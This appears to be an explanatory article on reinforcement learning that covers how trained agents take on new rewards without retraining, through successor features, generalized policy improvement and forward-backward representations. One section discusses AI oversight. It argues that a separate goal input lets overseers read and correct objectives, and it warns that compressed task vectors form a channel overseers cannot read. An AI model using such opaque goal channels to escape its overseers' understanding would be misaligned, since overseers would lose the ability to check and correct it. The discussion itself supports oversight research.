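# Giving trained agents new rewards without retraining: methods, performance and commercial value

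## What does it mean to give a trained agent a new goal without retraining it?

Retargeting means making an already trained agent pursue a new reward or goal without training it again. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Usually a designer specifies one reward and the agent trains on it at length, so a new job requires new training. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also built agents that take the reward or goal as a separate input at the time of use.

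### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

A heating controller for a house is an example of an agent. Its environment is the house, including the boiler, the weather and the occupants. The state describes the environment at one moment: the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the hour, who is up, and whether the boiler is running. Every quarter of an hour the agent takes an action, either firing the boiler or leaving it off, and the house moves to a new state. The dynamics are the rules that determine how one state follows another. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function gives each state a number, say +1 for a quarter-hour in which somebody is up and the rooms are warm, and −0.3 for a quarter-hour of burning gas. The states, actions, dynamics and reward function together form a Markov decision process, provided that the next state depends only on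 the present state and action and not on the earlier history.

The agent tries to maximize its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes a 15-step route to it and 0.84 if it takes a 17-step route. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction will end at the next step, so a γ of 0.95 suits an agent that expects to continue for about 20 steps, or five hours in the heating example.

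The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Suppose it is six in the morning and the house is cold. The household gets up at seven and leaves at nine. The boiler needs an hour to warm the rooms, which then stay warm until nine, and the policy is to fire until the rooms are warm. Firing now brings four rewards of −0.3 and then eight of +1. Waiting a quarter of an hour brings one reward of 0, then four of −0.3 and seven of +1. With γ = 0.95, Q is 4.37 for firing and 3.61 for waiting, although waiting has the higher immediate reward (0 against −0.3). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run performance. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with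 the highest Q in each state.

Now the family goes on holiday. Warm rooms earn nothing, gas still costs money, and under the old policy the two Q-values fall to −1.11 and −1.06. The best policy is to leave the boiler off, which earns 0. The walls, the boiler and the weather haven't changed, so whatever the agent learned about how the house warms up is still true. In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) defines a task by its reward function, so the holiday is a new task in the same environment.

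### Objectives in the weights and objectives as inputs

In ordinary training, the learning algorithm uses each reward to adjust the agent's weights, the numbers inside its neural network. Once training ends, the engineer can delete the reward function without changing the agent's behavior. The objective remains only through its effect on the weights, mixed up with everything the agent learned about the house, so there is no entry that an owner could change from "warm at seven" to "keep the pipes from freezing". *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) calls such agents specialized and contrasts them with "controllable" agents, which would take a description of any task in their environment and immediately know what to do.

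A controllable agent needs a goal input. An ordinary policy is written π(a | s), while a controllable agent's policy is π(a | s, z), where z is a task vector, a short list of numbers that encodes the reward, goal or demonstration. The oldest version replaces z with a target state g, and Murphy notes that researchers sometimes call the result a universal policy. The dial on a household thermostat is a very simple goal input, but it can only be set to a temperature, not to "twenty degrees, unless gas is expensive today". Touati and colleagues point out that methods built around goal states cannot handle dense rewards, which assign graded numbers to many states. This limitation motivates the larger aim of building an agent that accepts any reward function.

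Retargeting in this sense changes the agent's goal but not its environment. If the owner replaces the windows, the house loses heat more slowly, and adapting to that is not retargeting. The term "zero-shot" is confusing because it covers both. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses it for policies that cope with unfamiliar situations at deployment, and Jeen uses it for both new tasks and new domains. An agent can have one ability without the other. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) found that forward-backward agents, one of the main designs for accepting new rewards, cannot produce reasonable policies once the dynamics differ from those of training.

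### How much work a new reward takes

The easiest way to handle a new reward is to select a policy that the agent already has. During pretraining, the agent learns a family of policies, one for each value of a task vector z, and a short calculation turns the new reward into a z. In most of the experiments by Touati and colleagues, the agent received 10,000 states labeled with their rewards and used them to compute a z of 50 numbers. Its weights did not change, and it did not practice the new task.

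Planning also leaves the weights unchanged, but it takes more computation. The agent uses a world model, a learned predictor of what follows each action, to try out sequences of actions. It scores them with the new reward and carries out the most promising one. Because the agent has to keep computing as it acts, a robot that must react within milliseconds may not have time to plan.

Brief fine-tuning lets the agent practice the new task. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) started from the policy that instant selection provides and improved its performance by 10 to 40 percent within a few tens of episodes. They froze the policy network, which has millions of weights, and searched only over the task vector, which has hundreds of components. Whether this counts as retargeting is debatable, because the agent practices but its policy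 weights don't change. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, does not always reduce the training needed. Jeen pretrained agents on a small, poor dataset and then trained them on a better one. After 250,000 learning steps, they did no better than agents trained from scratch on the better data.

Full retraining starts again with the new reward and an untrained network. According to Jeen, this typically takes billions of interactions with the environment for hard problems, so it mostly happens in simulators.

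### Zero-shot reinforcement learning and its boundary

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is the formal name for instant selection that is meant to work for any reward function. Touati and colleagues start from a Markov decision process without the reward, (S, A, P, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the transition probabilities and γ the discount factor. The agent observes transitions without reward labels, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and uses them to compute a compact representation of the environment. When someone later specifies a reward function, the agent must produce a good policy from this representation using only elementary computations, with no further planning or learning.

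When reading results, it matters how the agent receives the reward and how well it must then perform. Touati and colleagues call a method truly zero-shot only if the reward comes as an explicit formula, such as 1 at a known goal state and 0 everywhere else. If the reward comes as a set of labeled examples, they call the method few-shot and zero-planning, because somebody had to collect the labels. The definition above also sets no threshold for "good". *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first requires optimal performance on any reward, but its more precise definition requires only a policy close to optimal.

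*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) restates the problem as a family of decision processes that share everything except the reward. The rewards for the later tasks come from a distribution unknown during training. The agent may see rewards in training if they are arbitrary and carry no information about those tasks. After training, the framework forbids further adjustment of the weights, explicit planning and "substantial computation". It forbids the first two because fine-tuning and planning both create policies that the learned representation did not already contain. A zero-shot agent must already have a suitable policy stored in some form and only has to find it.

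The remaining question is how much searching is allowed. Touati and colleagues point out that zero-shot reinforcement learning would be trivial if an agent could learn the best policy in advance for every possible reward, up to some precision. In practice there are far too many rewards. Di Ventura and colleagues use a toy grid-world with 104 states, and ten possible reward levels per state would give 10¹⁰⁴ reward functions. A practical agent must exploit what tasks have in common. Some designs do this by storing a modest number of policies and, when the reward arrives, checking which would do best.

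Di Ventura and colleagues propose "instant extraction" as the strict end of the definition. A method meets it if the computation needed to get a policy for a new reward does not grow with the number of policies the representation encodes. An agent that computes z and feeds it to a single network qualifies. An agent that evaluates its stored policies one after another does not, although it creates nothing new and may finish quickly, because doubling the number of policies doubles the computation. Di Ventura and colleagues place such methods in a "fuzzy region" beyond the strict end and set no outer limit, since the procedures vary too much for one bound to suit them all.

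The criterion is more useful for classifying algorithms than for helping a buyer choose one. It concerns how computation scales, not how long it takes, so a search over five stored policies fails even if it takes only a millisecond. It also leaves out the work of specifying the reward, though labeling 10,000 states may take longer than any search. Neither instant extraction nor the older definition limits the work done before the reward is known.

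### Toplines

A retargeted agent's raw score means little by itself, so researchers compare it with a topline, the score of an agent trained on the task being tested. Touati and colleagues used two toplines, both from agents trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The online agent learned from the task's rewards while practicing freely in the environment. The offline agent learned from the same fixed dataset as the zero-shot agents, with the task's rewards added.

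The offline comparison is the fair test because both agents have the same experience, so a gap between them shows how much performance is lost by not knowing the task in advance. A gap with the online topline could equally come from a dataset that lacks the right states. The best zero-shot method in the study reached 81 percent of the offline topline, averaged over tasks and datasets.

But an agent can score a high percentage of the topline and still perform badly if the topline itself is low. Touati and colleagues report that offline TD3 did badly on some datasets, most clearly on one where it did badly at every task with a simulated four-legged robot. If the offline topline scores 200 points, the retargeted agent 190, and an agent with free practice 900, the retargeted agent reaches 95 percent of the topline but is still poor at the job. Anyone who wants to use the agent needs to see both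 comparisons.

A fair comparison of computing efficiency gives both methods the same amount of computing power. If pretraining an agent for all rewards took ten times the computing power of training one for a single reward, equal scores don't show that the general agent is more efficient. It becomes more efficient only when it is used for enough tasks to make up for the extra pretraining.

### What a separate goal input might be worth

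People who worry about controlling AI systems have a safety reason to want a separate goal input. It lets an overseer read the goal before the agent acts, keep a record of it, and correct it without disturbing the agent's skills. If training has built the goal into the network's weights, the overseer has to infer it from the agent's behavior or the network's internals, and has no simple way to edit it. But a general agent that takes its goal as an input scores lower than one trained for the task, so a developer under competitive pressure may choose the specialized agent.

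One agent that takes its goal as an input can serve many tasks and customers, which may partly or wholly make up for the drawbacks of keeping the goal separate. If so, developers would have ordinary business reasons to keep objectives separate, and people who want readable objectives would not have to rely on regulation or goodwill alone. This claim could be wrong if specialized agents perform so much better that buyers prefer them, or if preparing an agent for every reward costs more than training for the few rewards anyone wants.

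It could also succeed commercially and still disappoint the overseers. Customers pay for an agent that takes instructions, and those instructions can go through a channel that nobody can read. An overseer can understand a reward function written as a formula, but not the fifty numbers of a task vector. Converting the formula into the vector can also lose information. Sikchi and colleagues describe how an agent approximates a new reward with the features it learned in pretraining, which may strip out crucial parts of the task. If the reward has nothing in common with those features, the approximation is zero everywhere and gives the agent no information about the task. An overseer who has read the formula would then know what somebody asked for, but not necessarily what the agent is pursuing.

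## How can an agent judge its actions under a reward it was never trained on?

In the heating example, the family's holiday changed the old policy's Q-values, but the policy would still burn gas and warm the rooms in the same quarter-hours as before. An agent can use this if it learns the effects of each of its policies and stores them separately from the reward.

### Counting future visits

In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it. Two spots on either side of a wall are close together on a map, but an agent starting from them ends up in different places, so what it learns about one shouldn't automatically carry over to the other. Dayan learned these descriptions with temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction toward the one the agent makes a step later, and tested them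 on a navigation task.

Researchers call the result the successor representation, M. For a given policy, M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to state s′ that an agent starting in s should expect, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γᵗ instead of 1:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s′} | s₀ = s ]

The term in curly brackets is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. Each visit to s′ earns r(s′), so the value of starting in s is the sum of M(s, s′) r(s′) over all states s′. If the agent also fixes its first action a, the same sum gives the Q-function. In matrix form, Q = Mr, where M has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state, and r lists the reward of each state.

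For a fixed policy, Q is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles Q, and the Q-function for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their Q-functions. The Q-function of the best policy is not linear, because the best policy changes with the reward (start the boiler at six on a working day, leave it off on holiday). An agent that has M for its old policy can compute how well that policy would do under any reward, but the policy may do badly under the new one.

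The table is also large. For the 104-state grid-world in the previous section, M would have 10,816 entries for each policy, before counting actions. A house whose temperature varies continuously has no finite list of states.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visits to individual states with a short list of features, φ, which the agent can measure at every step. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ · w, where w holds one weight per feature. In the house, the first feature could be 1 when somebody is up and the rooms are warm, and the second could be 1 when the boiler is burning gas. The working-day reward then has weights (1, −0.3), and the holiday reward has weights (0, −0.3).

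The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sum of future features under a given policy, ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]. Writing φ · w for each reward in the return gives

Q(s, a) = E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …] = ψ(s, a) · w

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the sum. ψ then depends on the dynamics and the policy, while w contains everything about the task. At six in the morning, ψ is (5.48, 3.71) for firing now and (4.67, 3.52) for waiting a quarter of an hour. Multiplying by (1, −0.3) gives the working-day Q-values of 4.37 and 3.61, and (0, −0.3) gives the holiday values of −1.11 and −1.06. If gas became three times as expensive, the weights (1, −0.9) would give 2.14 and 1.50, and firing would still be the better choice.

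To learn ψ, the agent uses the recursion that it would use for an ordinary Q-function, known as the Bellman equation:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, π(s′))]

The features to come are the features of this step plus γ times those that follow from the next state. For example, burning gas for four quarter-hours counts as 1 + 0.95 × 2.85 = 3.71, where 2.85 is the discounted count for the last three. Each feature takes the place of the reward, so any algorithm that can learn a Q-function can learn ψ, but it has to learn one function per feature.

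For a new task, the agent needs only the reward weights w. If the designer defines the reward in terms of the features, that definition already gives w. Otherwise, the agent can estimate w by linear regression on example states and their rewards. It can then evaluate a stored policy with one inner product per action.

### Generalized policy improvement

An agent that can evaluate its old policies under the new reward still has to choose actions. For a single policy, the classical method is policy improvement, which takes the action with the highest Q-value under that policy in every state. Richard Bellman proved that the resulting policy is never worse than the original. This solves the heating problem on holiday. At six, waiting (−1.06) beats firing (−1.11), and waiting remains better at every later quarter-hour because delaying the same negative reward discounts it further. The boiler never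 comes on, and the agent earns 0, the best possible return, whereas its stored policy would have heated an empty house.

Barreto and colleagues extended the rule to several stored policies and called it generalized policy improvement. In each state, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Suppose an agent has stored two policies, and its two features count the coffees and the portions of food it picks up. It can now take action a or action b. Successor features of (4, 1) for action a under policy 1 mean that if the agent takes a now and then follows policy 1, it can expect a discounted total of 4 coffees and 1 portion of food.

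| Policy followed afterwards | Action now | Successor features | Value with w = (1, −0.5) | Value with w = (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | a | (4, 1) | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |
| Policy 1 | b | (2, 2) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 |
| Policy 2 | a | (1, 3) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.2 + 3 = 3.2 |
| Policy 2 | b | (0, 4) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

With weights (1, −0.5), the agent is rewarded for coffee and penalized for food. The best value for a is 3.5 and the best for b is 1, so the agent takes a. With weights (0.2, 1), food counts five times as much as coffee. The best values are then 3.2 for a and 4 for b, so the agent takes b. Switching to the new weights takes eight multiplications and leaves ψ unchanged.

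The agent repeats the comparison in every state, so it can switch between policies along the way. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate this with a commuter who knows three routes to the office. One route passes café A, another passes café B, and a roundabout one goes through a park to A and then on to B. When the commuter wants both good coffee and good food, the first route looks best from home. At café A the commuter compares again, and the rest of the roundabout route looks best. The resulting trip, home to A to B to the office, is better than any of the three known routes.

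Switching between policies is safe when the Q-values are exact. An agent that takes the highest-valued action and then follows the policy behind that value will receive that value on average. If it can choose again at the next state, it will change policy only when another offers at least as much from there. The same holds at every later state, so each chance to switch either raises the expected return or leaves it unchanged.

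Learned Q-values contain errors, and the theorem on generalized policy improvement allows for them. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, then for every state and action

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

The new policy π is at least as good as the best stored policy, minus a penalty for the errors. With γ = 0.95, the penalty can reach 40ε. In the heating example, an error of 0.1 could reduce the value by up to 4, nearly the whole value of warming the house for breakfast. The theorem gives the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

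This compares the new policy only with the old ones. A second theorem compares it with the best policy for the new task, Q*, on the assumption that each stored policy was optimal for some earlier task with weights wⱼ:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the maximum length of the feature vector, and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. ε now includes errors in the fitted w as well as in ψ. The bound makes precise the idea that an agent should do well on a task that closely resembles one it has solved.

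The bound can still be too loose to be useful. The holiday weights are a distance of 1 from the working-day weights, so even with perfect estimates the bound on the loss is at least 40. An agent that burned gas in every quarter-hour forever would lose only 6. The formula is more helpful for deciding which policies to store. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a policy to the library only when the new task's weights are far enough from all the stored ones.

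### The transfer experiments

The 2016 experiments began with a simulated square divided into four rooms. The agent started in one room, had to reach a goal in the farthest, and picked up objects by passing over them. The 12 objects belonged to three classes, and each task gave every class its own reward, drawn at random between −1 and 1. Reaching the goal always earned a reward of 1. The agents faced 250 tasks in a row, each lasting 20,000 steps, and were told when the task changed.

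Barreto and colleagues compared three learners. Q-learning started from scratch on each task. Probabilistic policy reuse, an existing transfer method, sometimes let an old policy choose the actions, favoring those that had scored well. The third learner stored the successor features of every policy it had learned and chose its actions by generalized policy improvement. Its average return was more than double that of policy reuse, which had about double the return of Q-learning. The researchers tried 9 parameter settings for their own method and 27 for policy reuse and kept the best of each, so poor tuning of policy reuse does not explain the gap.

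They then ran their method without generalized policy improvement, so the agent kept its successor features from one task to the next but used only the current set to choose actions. This version was ahead of policy reuse at first, and later the two improved at the same rate. The full method stayed ahead of both. Splitting value into ψ and w gave the agent an early advantage, but most of the lasting advantage came from using all the stored sets.

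All three agents kept learning during each task, so the experiment measures how much old knowledge speeds up new learning more than it measures strict retargeting. Q-learning with 20,000 steps per task is also not a demanding topline.

The other experiment from 2016 comes closer to retargeting. A simulated arm with two joints had to bring its tip to one of 12 target positions. The agent, which used neural networks to predict the successor features, trained on four of the targets for 200,000 steps each, and the researchers tested it on all 12. It came close to the best possible performance on each of the four soon after it started training on that target. Its performance on the other eight rose at the same time, although it had no policy trained for them.

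But the features in this experiment were the (negative) distances from the arm's tip to all 12 targets. The reward for each test target was one of these features, so throughout training the agent was learning to predict the same quantities it would later be tested on. The result shows that four stored policies can be combined to serve eight other goals, but not how well an agent would do on a goal that nobody had listed beforehand.

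The 2020 follow-up tested a smaller library of two learned policies, one that seeks coffee and one that seeks food. The agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food, and a new object appeared at random whenever it picked one up. McGill University's *General Value Functions, General Policy Evaluation and General Policy Improvement* (2024), a set of lecture slides that reproduces pages of the journal article, puts the number of possible grid configurations at around 10¹⁵, far too many to store in a table. On a task that rewarded coffee and penalized food, the agent performed reasonably well from the first step, although it had never practiced avoiding anything. Q-learning, trained specifically on that task, started far lower and improved slowly but eventually overtook it.

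Barreto and colleagues also report results outside toy grids. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in three directions could walk in any direction, and the method worked in a three-dimensional environment that the agent saw in first person.

### Where the features come from

An agent can judge its actions only under rewards that its features can express. In a finite environment, one feature for each possible transition is enough to express every reward, according to the McGill University slides. But a grid-world with 104 states and four actions would then need 43,264 features, and the agent would again have to store a huge table. In practice, somebody picks a short list of features, and that choice determines which tasks the agent can take on.

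A poor list of features can mislead the agent. Suppose the holidaying family sets a reward of −1 for every quarter-hour with frozen pipes. Neither feature in the heating example measures the state of the pipes. In most of the labeled examples with frozen pipes, the boiler is off and nobody is up, so both features are 0 and no weights can produce the penalty. Suppose also that the boiler was running in 100 quarter-hours, always in cold rooms, and the pipes were still frozen in 10 of them. The regression can fit those penalties only by giving gas a weight of −0.1, so the agent leaves the boiler off while the pipes freeze.

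Barreto and colleagues showed that an agent can learn its features. In a four-room environment, one version of their method learned them from the experience Q-learning gathered on the first 20 tasks, and it reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features. Learning them was fairly easy, since the 20 tasks were of the same kind as the later ones and the inputs contained what was needed to reconstruct the exact features. Performance declined gradually when the researchers added random noise to the features or included objects irrelevant to the reward.

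*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) uses the rewards of training tasks as the features, so the designer doesn't have to invent them. It also extends the guarantee to tasks that the features cannot express exactly. Synced's *DeepMind & McGill Employ Operations Generalization to Divide & Conquer Complex RL Problems* (2020) explains that when the new reward is close to a weighted sum of rewards the agent has already trained on, the new problem reduces to linear regression. Someone must still choose training tasks whose rewards can be combined into the ones customers will want.

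When a person chooses the features, the weights are at least easy to interpret. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose goods stay the same while their prices change. In that example, w is the current list of prices.

### When every stored policy is poor

Even with perfect features, the agent chooses only among the consequences of policies it already has. Zhu, Wang and Han (2024) note in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-shot Policy Optimization* that successor features make it easy to evaluate a policy under a new reward, but finding a good policy for that reward can still be hard.

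An agent in a large open grid with a reward in a single cell might have two stored policies, one that always moves right and one that always moves down. If it starts several rows above the goal and several columns to its left, both policies miss the goal. Every Q-value is therefore 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another. It may never reach the goal, although it could by going right and then down. The theorem still holds, because the agent does no worse than two policies that earn nothing. Similarly, without the roundabout route in memory, the commuter comparing options at café A would never consider café B.

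The coffee and food example fails less obviously. With weights (−1, −1), picking up either object is penalized, and the four values in the table become −5, −4, −4 and −4. An agent that avoided every object would earn 0. An agent that reconsiders its choice at each step may avoid some of them, but its guarantee is no higher than −4, because both stored policies seek out objects.

A bigger library of policies helps, and consulting it takes little compute. With 250 policies and four actions, a decision takes 1,000 inner products. Most of the compute goes into training the policies that fill the library. Covering every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in half-unit steps takes 125 policies for three weights, but about 10³⁵ for fifty. The agents that Touati and colleagues tested avoid this by learning one network for all task vectors.

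## How can an agent prepare a policy for every reward in advance?

An agent can learn one network that produces a different policy for each task vector z, instead of storing separate policies. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed the forward-backward (FB) representation, which does this using only transitions without reward labels. They proved that, if training is perfect, the representation contains an optimal policy for every reward.

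### Splitting future visits into two parts

The method starts from M, the table of expected future visits. Where states vary continuously, the successor measure replaces the table and gives the discounted time that a policy will spend in any set of states, such as all those between 19 and 20 degrees. An FB representation approximates it, for every policy in the family, by a product:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

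F and B are neural networks that each output d numbers, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. The forward part, F, describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The backward part, B, describes how agents reach s′. When the inner product of F and B is large, s′ is easy to reach from s. Touati and Ollivier found that states on opposite sides of a maze wall ended up far apart in the learned representation, much as Dayan had wanted.

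The same z also defines the policy. In each state, policy z takes the action with the highest inner product of F and z:

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z) · z

### Why the resulting policy is optimal

Suppose the factorization is exact. The Q-function of any policy is the sum of M times the reward over all states, so for policy z

Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · E[r(s′)B(s′)]

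The expectation at the end is a list of d numbers, z_r, that depends on the reward but not on the policy. The value of any policy z under the new reward is then F(s, a, z) · z_r.

The policy with index z_r has the Q-function F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, and by definition it takes the action that maximizes this Q-function in every state. Policy improvement would therefore leave it unchanged, and a policy that policy improvement cannot change is optimal.

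To handle a new reward, the agent therefore only has to compute

z_r = E[r(s)B(s)]

and follow the policy with that index. With 10,000 labeled states and d = 50, this takes about 500,000 multiplications. The states must come from the same distribution as the training data, because ρ is part of the factorization.

If someone specifies the goal directly, the agent doesn't need labeled states. To reach a state g, it sets z = B(g). To reach g while avoiding f, it sets z = B(g) − λB(f), where λ controls how strongly it avoids f. If two goals are equally good, it adds their B vectors. The best Q-function for two goals is not the sum of the Q-functions for each, but F can account for this because it takes z as an input. Touati and Ollivier's agents solved such tasks without further training in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game *Ms. Pacman*. An agent trained only to reach single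 target states cannot combine goals in these ways.

### The training loss

Touati and colleagues later refined the training procedure. Each update uses a transition from the data (state s, action a, next state s₁), an unrelated state s′ from the same data, and a random z. The current policy z supplies the action a₁ that would follow in s₁. The loss is

L(F, B) = E[(F(s, a, z) · B(s′) − γF̄(s₁, a₁, z) · B̄(s′))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z) · B(s₁)]

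The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from moving too fast. The squared term pushes the predicted visits to s′ from the current state toward γ times the predicted visits from the next state. Predicting 0 everywhere would minimize this term, so the last term raises the prediction for s₁, the state the agent actually reached. Together, the two terms express the Bellman equation for visits, the counterpart of the one for successor features.

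The loss contains no reward, and every transition is useful for training because each one leads to some state. A second loss keeps the outputs of B uncorrelated and on a common scale, since otherwise the networks could double F and halve B without changing the product. A third focuses training on F · z, the only quantity the policies use. If actions are continuous, the agent cannot compare them all, so a separate policy network learns to approximate the best one.

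Using random pairs of states may make the updates noisy in a large environment, because most pairs have little to do with each other. Touati and Ollivier raised this concern but did not see the problem in their experiments, which were fairly small.

### What a short task vector loses

The proof needs an exact factorization, which requires a very long z. Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact factorization exists in a finite environment if d, the length of z, is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that the factorization cannot be exact with a smaller d. The four-room grid, with 104 states and four actions, would need a z of 416 numbers, and a house with continuous temperatures would need an infinitely long one. A larger neural network doesn't remove this limit, because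 the limit comes from the length of z.

Touati and colleagues explain that, for any finite d in a continuous environment, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of B, which are weighted sums of B's d outputs. Recent papers, including *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), state the guarantee in this narrower form.

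A small version of the heating example shows what happens to other rewards. Suppose the house has four equally likely states, depending on whether somebody is home and whether the boiler is on, and B has two outputs. The first is 1 if somebody is home and −1 if not. The second is 1 if the boiler is on and −1 if it is off. Because these outputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the agent effectively pursues the reward z · B(s).

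| State | B | Reward 1 | Pursued with z = (0.25, 0.25) | Reward 2 | Pursued with z = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, boiler on | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Home, boiler off | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Away, boiler on | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Away, boiler off | (−1, −1) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Reward 1 is given for heating the house while somebody is home. Only the first state has a nonzero reward, so z is a quarter of (1, 1), or (0.25, 0.25). The agent gets part of the task right, since it still prefers the first state to all others. But it also prefers having the boiler on when the house is empty, which Reward 1 doesn't reward. If the owner adds a penalty of 0.1 for running the boiler, z becomes (0.25, 0.2), and the agent still heats the empty house, although doing so now has a reward of -0.1.

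Reward 2 is for keeping the boiler on exactly when somebody is home, a reasonable goal for a heating controller. The four B vectors, weighted by 1, −1, −1 and 1, cancel out, so z is (0, 0). Every action has the value 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. A third output of B, equal to 1 when the boiler matches the occupancy and −1 when it doesn't, would fix both cases. The agent would recover Reward 2 exactly and Reward 1 up to a constant of 0.25, which doesn't affect the choice of actions if the task never ends.

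The formula for z returns a valid answer for any reward, with no warning that part of the task is missing. Many implementations also rescale z to a fixed length, which can make the problem worse. If a user estimated z for Reward 2 from 10,000 randomly chosen labeled states, each component would typically differ from its true value of 0 by about 0.01. Rescaling would turn that noise into a full-length task vector, and the agent would pursue a random task just as it would a real one. A user could catch the problem by comparing z · B(s) with the labeled rewards before letting the agent act.

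### Which rewards survive

A short z can still cover a useful set of tasks. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of positions, like the 12 hours on a clock. The agent can move one hour forward, move one hour back or stay. B gives the two coordinates of a position on the clock face, and F gives the coordinates of the position an action leads to. To go from 3 to 6, the agent gives a score of 0.5 to moving to 4, 0 to staying and −0.5 to moving to 2, so it moves to 4. Two numbers are enough for it to reach any of the 12 positions by the shortest route.

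They are not enough for every reward on the clock. If 12 and 4 are both goals, their B vectors add up to the vector for 2. The agent goes to 2, halfway between the goals, and stays there without earning any reward.

Learned representations tend to lose fine detail first when their dimension d is small. The successor measure adds up many steps, so differences that persist over long distances contribute more to it than local ones, and a low-dimensional approximation keeps the larger contributions. In a maze with d = 25, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal. With d = 75, the learned values were much less blurred. In *Ms. Pacman*, with 148 screen positions as goals, about 100 dimensions were enough to navigate from screen images.

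If designers know that all future rewards will depend only on the agent's position, they can also make pretraining easier by training B on the position alone, while F still receives the full state. The representation is then meant to cover any function of the position, including nonlinear ones, but it cannot express a reward that depends on anything else. As with hand-picked successor features, designers must decide in advance what customers may ask for.

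Touati and Ollivier also bound the harm from an imperfect factorization. If the average error in F · B is at most ε for the policy in question, that policy's return falls short of the best by at most 3ε / (1 − γ) times the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, an ε of 0.1 could reduce the return by up to 6, when the highest possible return is 20. The bound is useful only if ε is small, which a low-dimensional factorization does not ensure. Zheng and colleagues proved that whenever d is too small, there are rewards for which the error in the predicted optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large. The policy may still be good, because it depends only on which action ranks highest.

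### Whether training reaches the right answer

Even if d is large enough, training may not find the exact factorization. F must predict which states the agent will visit, but those visits depend on the policies, which F itself determines. Ordinary methods for evaluating a fixed policy converge because each Bellman update multiplies the error by at most γ. Zheng and colleagues showed that the FB update lacks this property, so the standard proof of convergence does not apply. They leave open whether training converges.

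One test of FB used a problem with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the right answers. From the first state, each action leads to one of the three states, and the agent can never leave the other two. After 100,000 training steps, FB's predictions still had an error of about 0.04, and its policies differed from the optimal ones.

Their alternative, one-step FB, removes the circular dependence by predicting the visits of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data. Given a new reward, the agent applies one round of classical policy improvement to that policy. In the boiler example, this was enough to keep the boiler off during the family's holiday. On the three-state problem, one-step FB's errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, although it was solving an easier problem than FB. It also scored higher than FB on average in ten benchmark domains.

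In exchange, one-step FB loses the guarantee of an optimal policy. If the best behavior differs from the data-collecting policy at many successive steps, a single policy improvement may not find it, even with perfect predictions. The benchmark results suggest this mattered less than the difficulty of training FB, at least on the tasks Zheng and colleagues used.

### Other ways to prepare

A more direct approach is to learn a universal value function, which takes a state, an action and a reward function and returns the best achievable value. But a reward function is too large to input directly, so the designer must compress it first. Di Ventura and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

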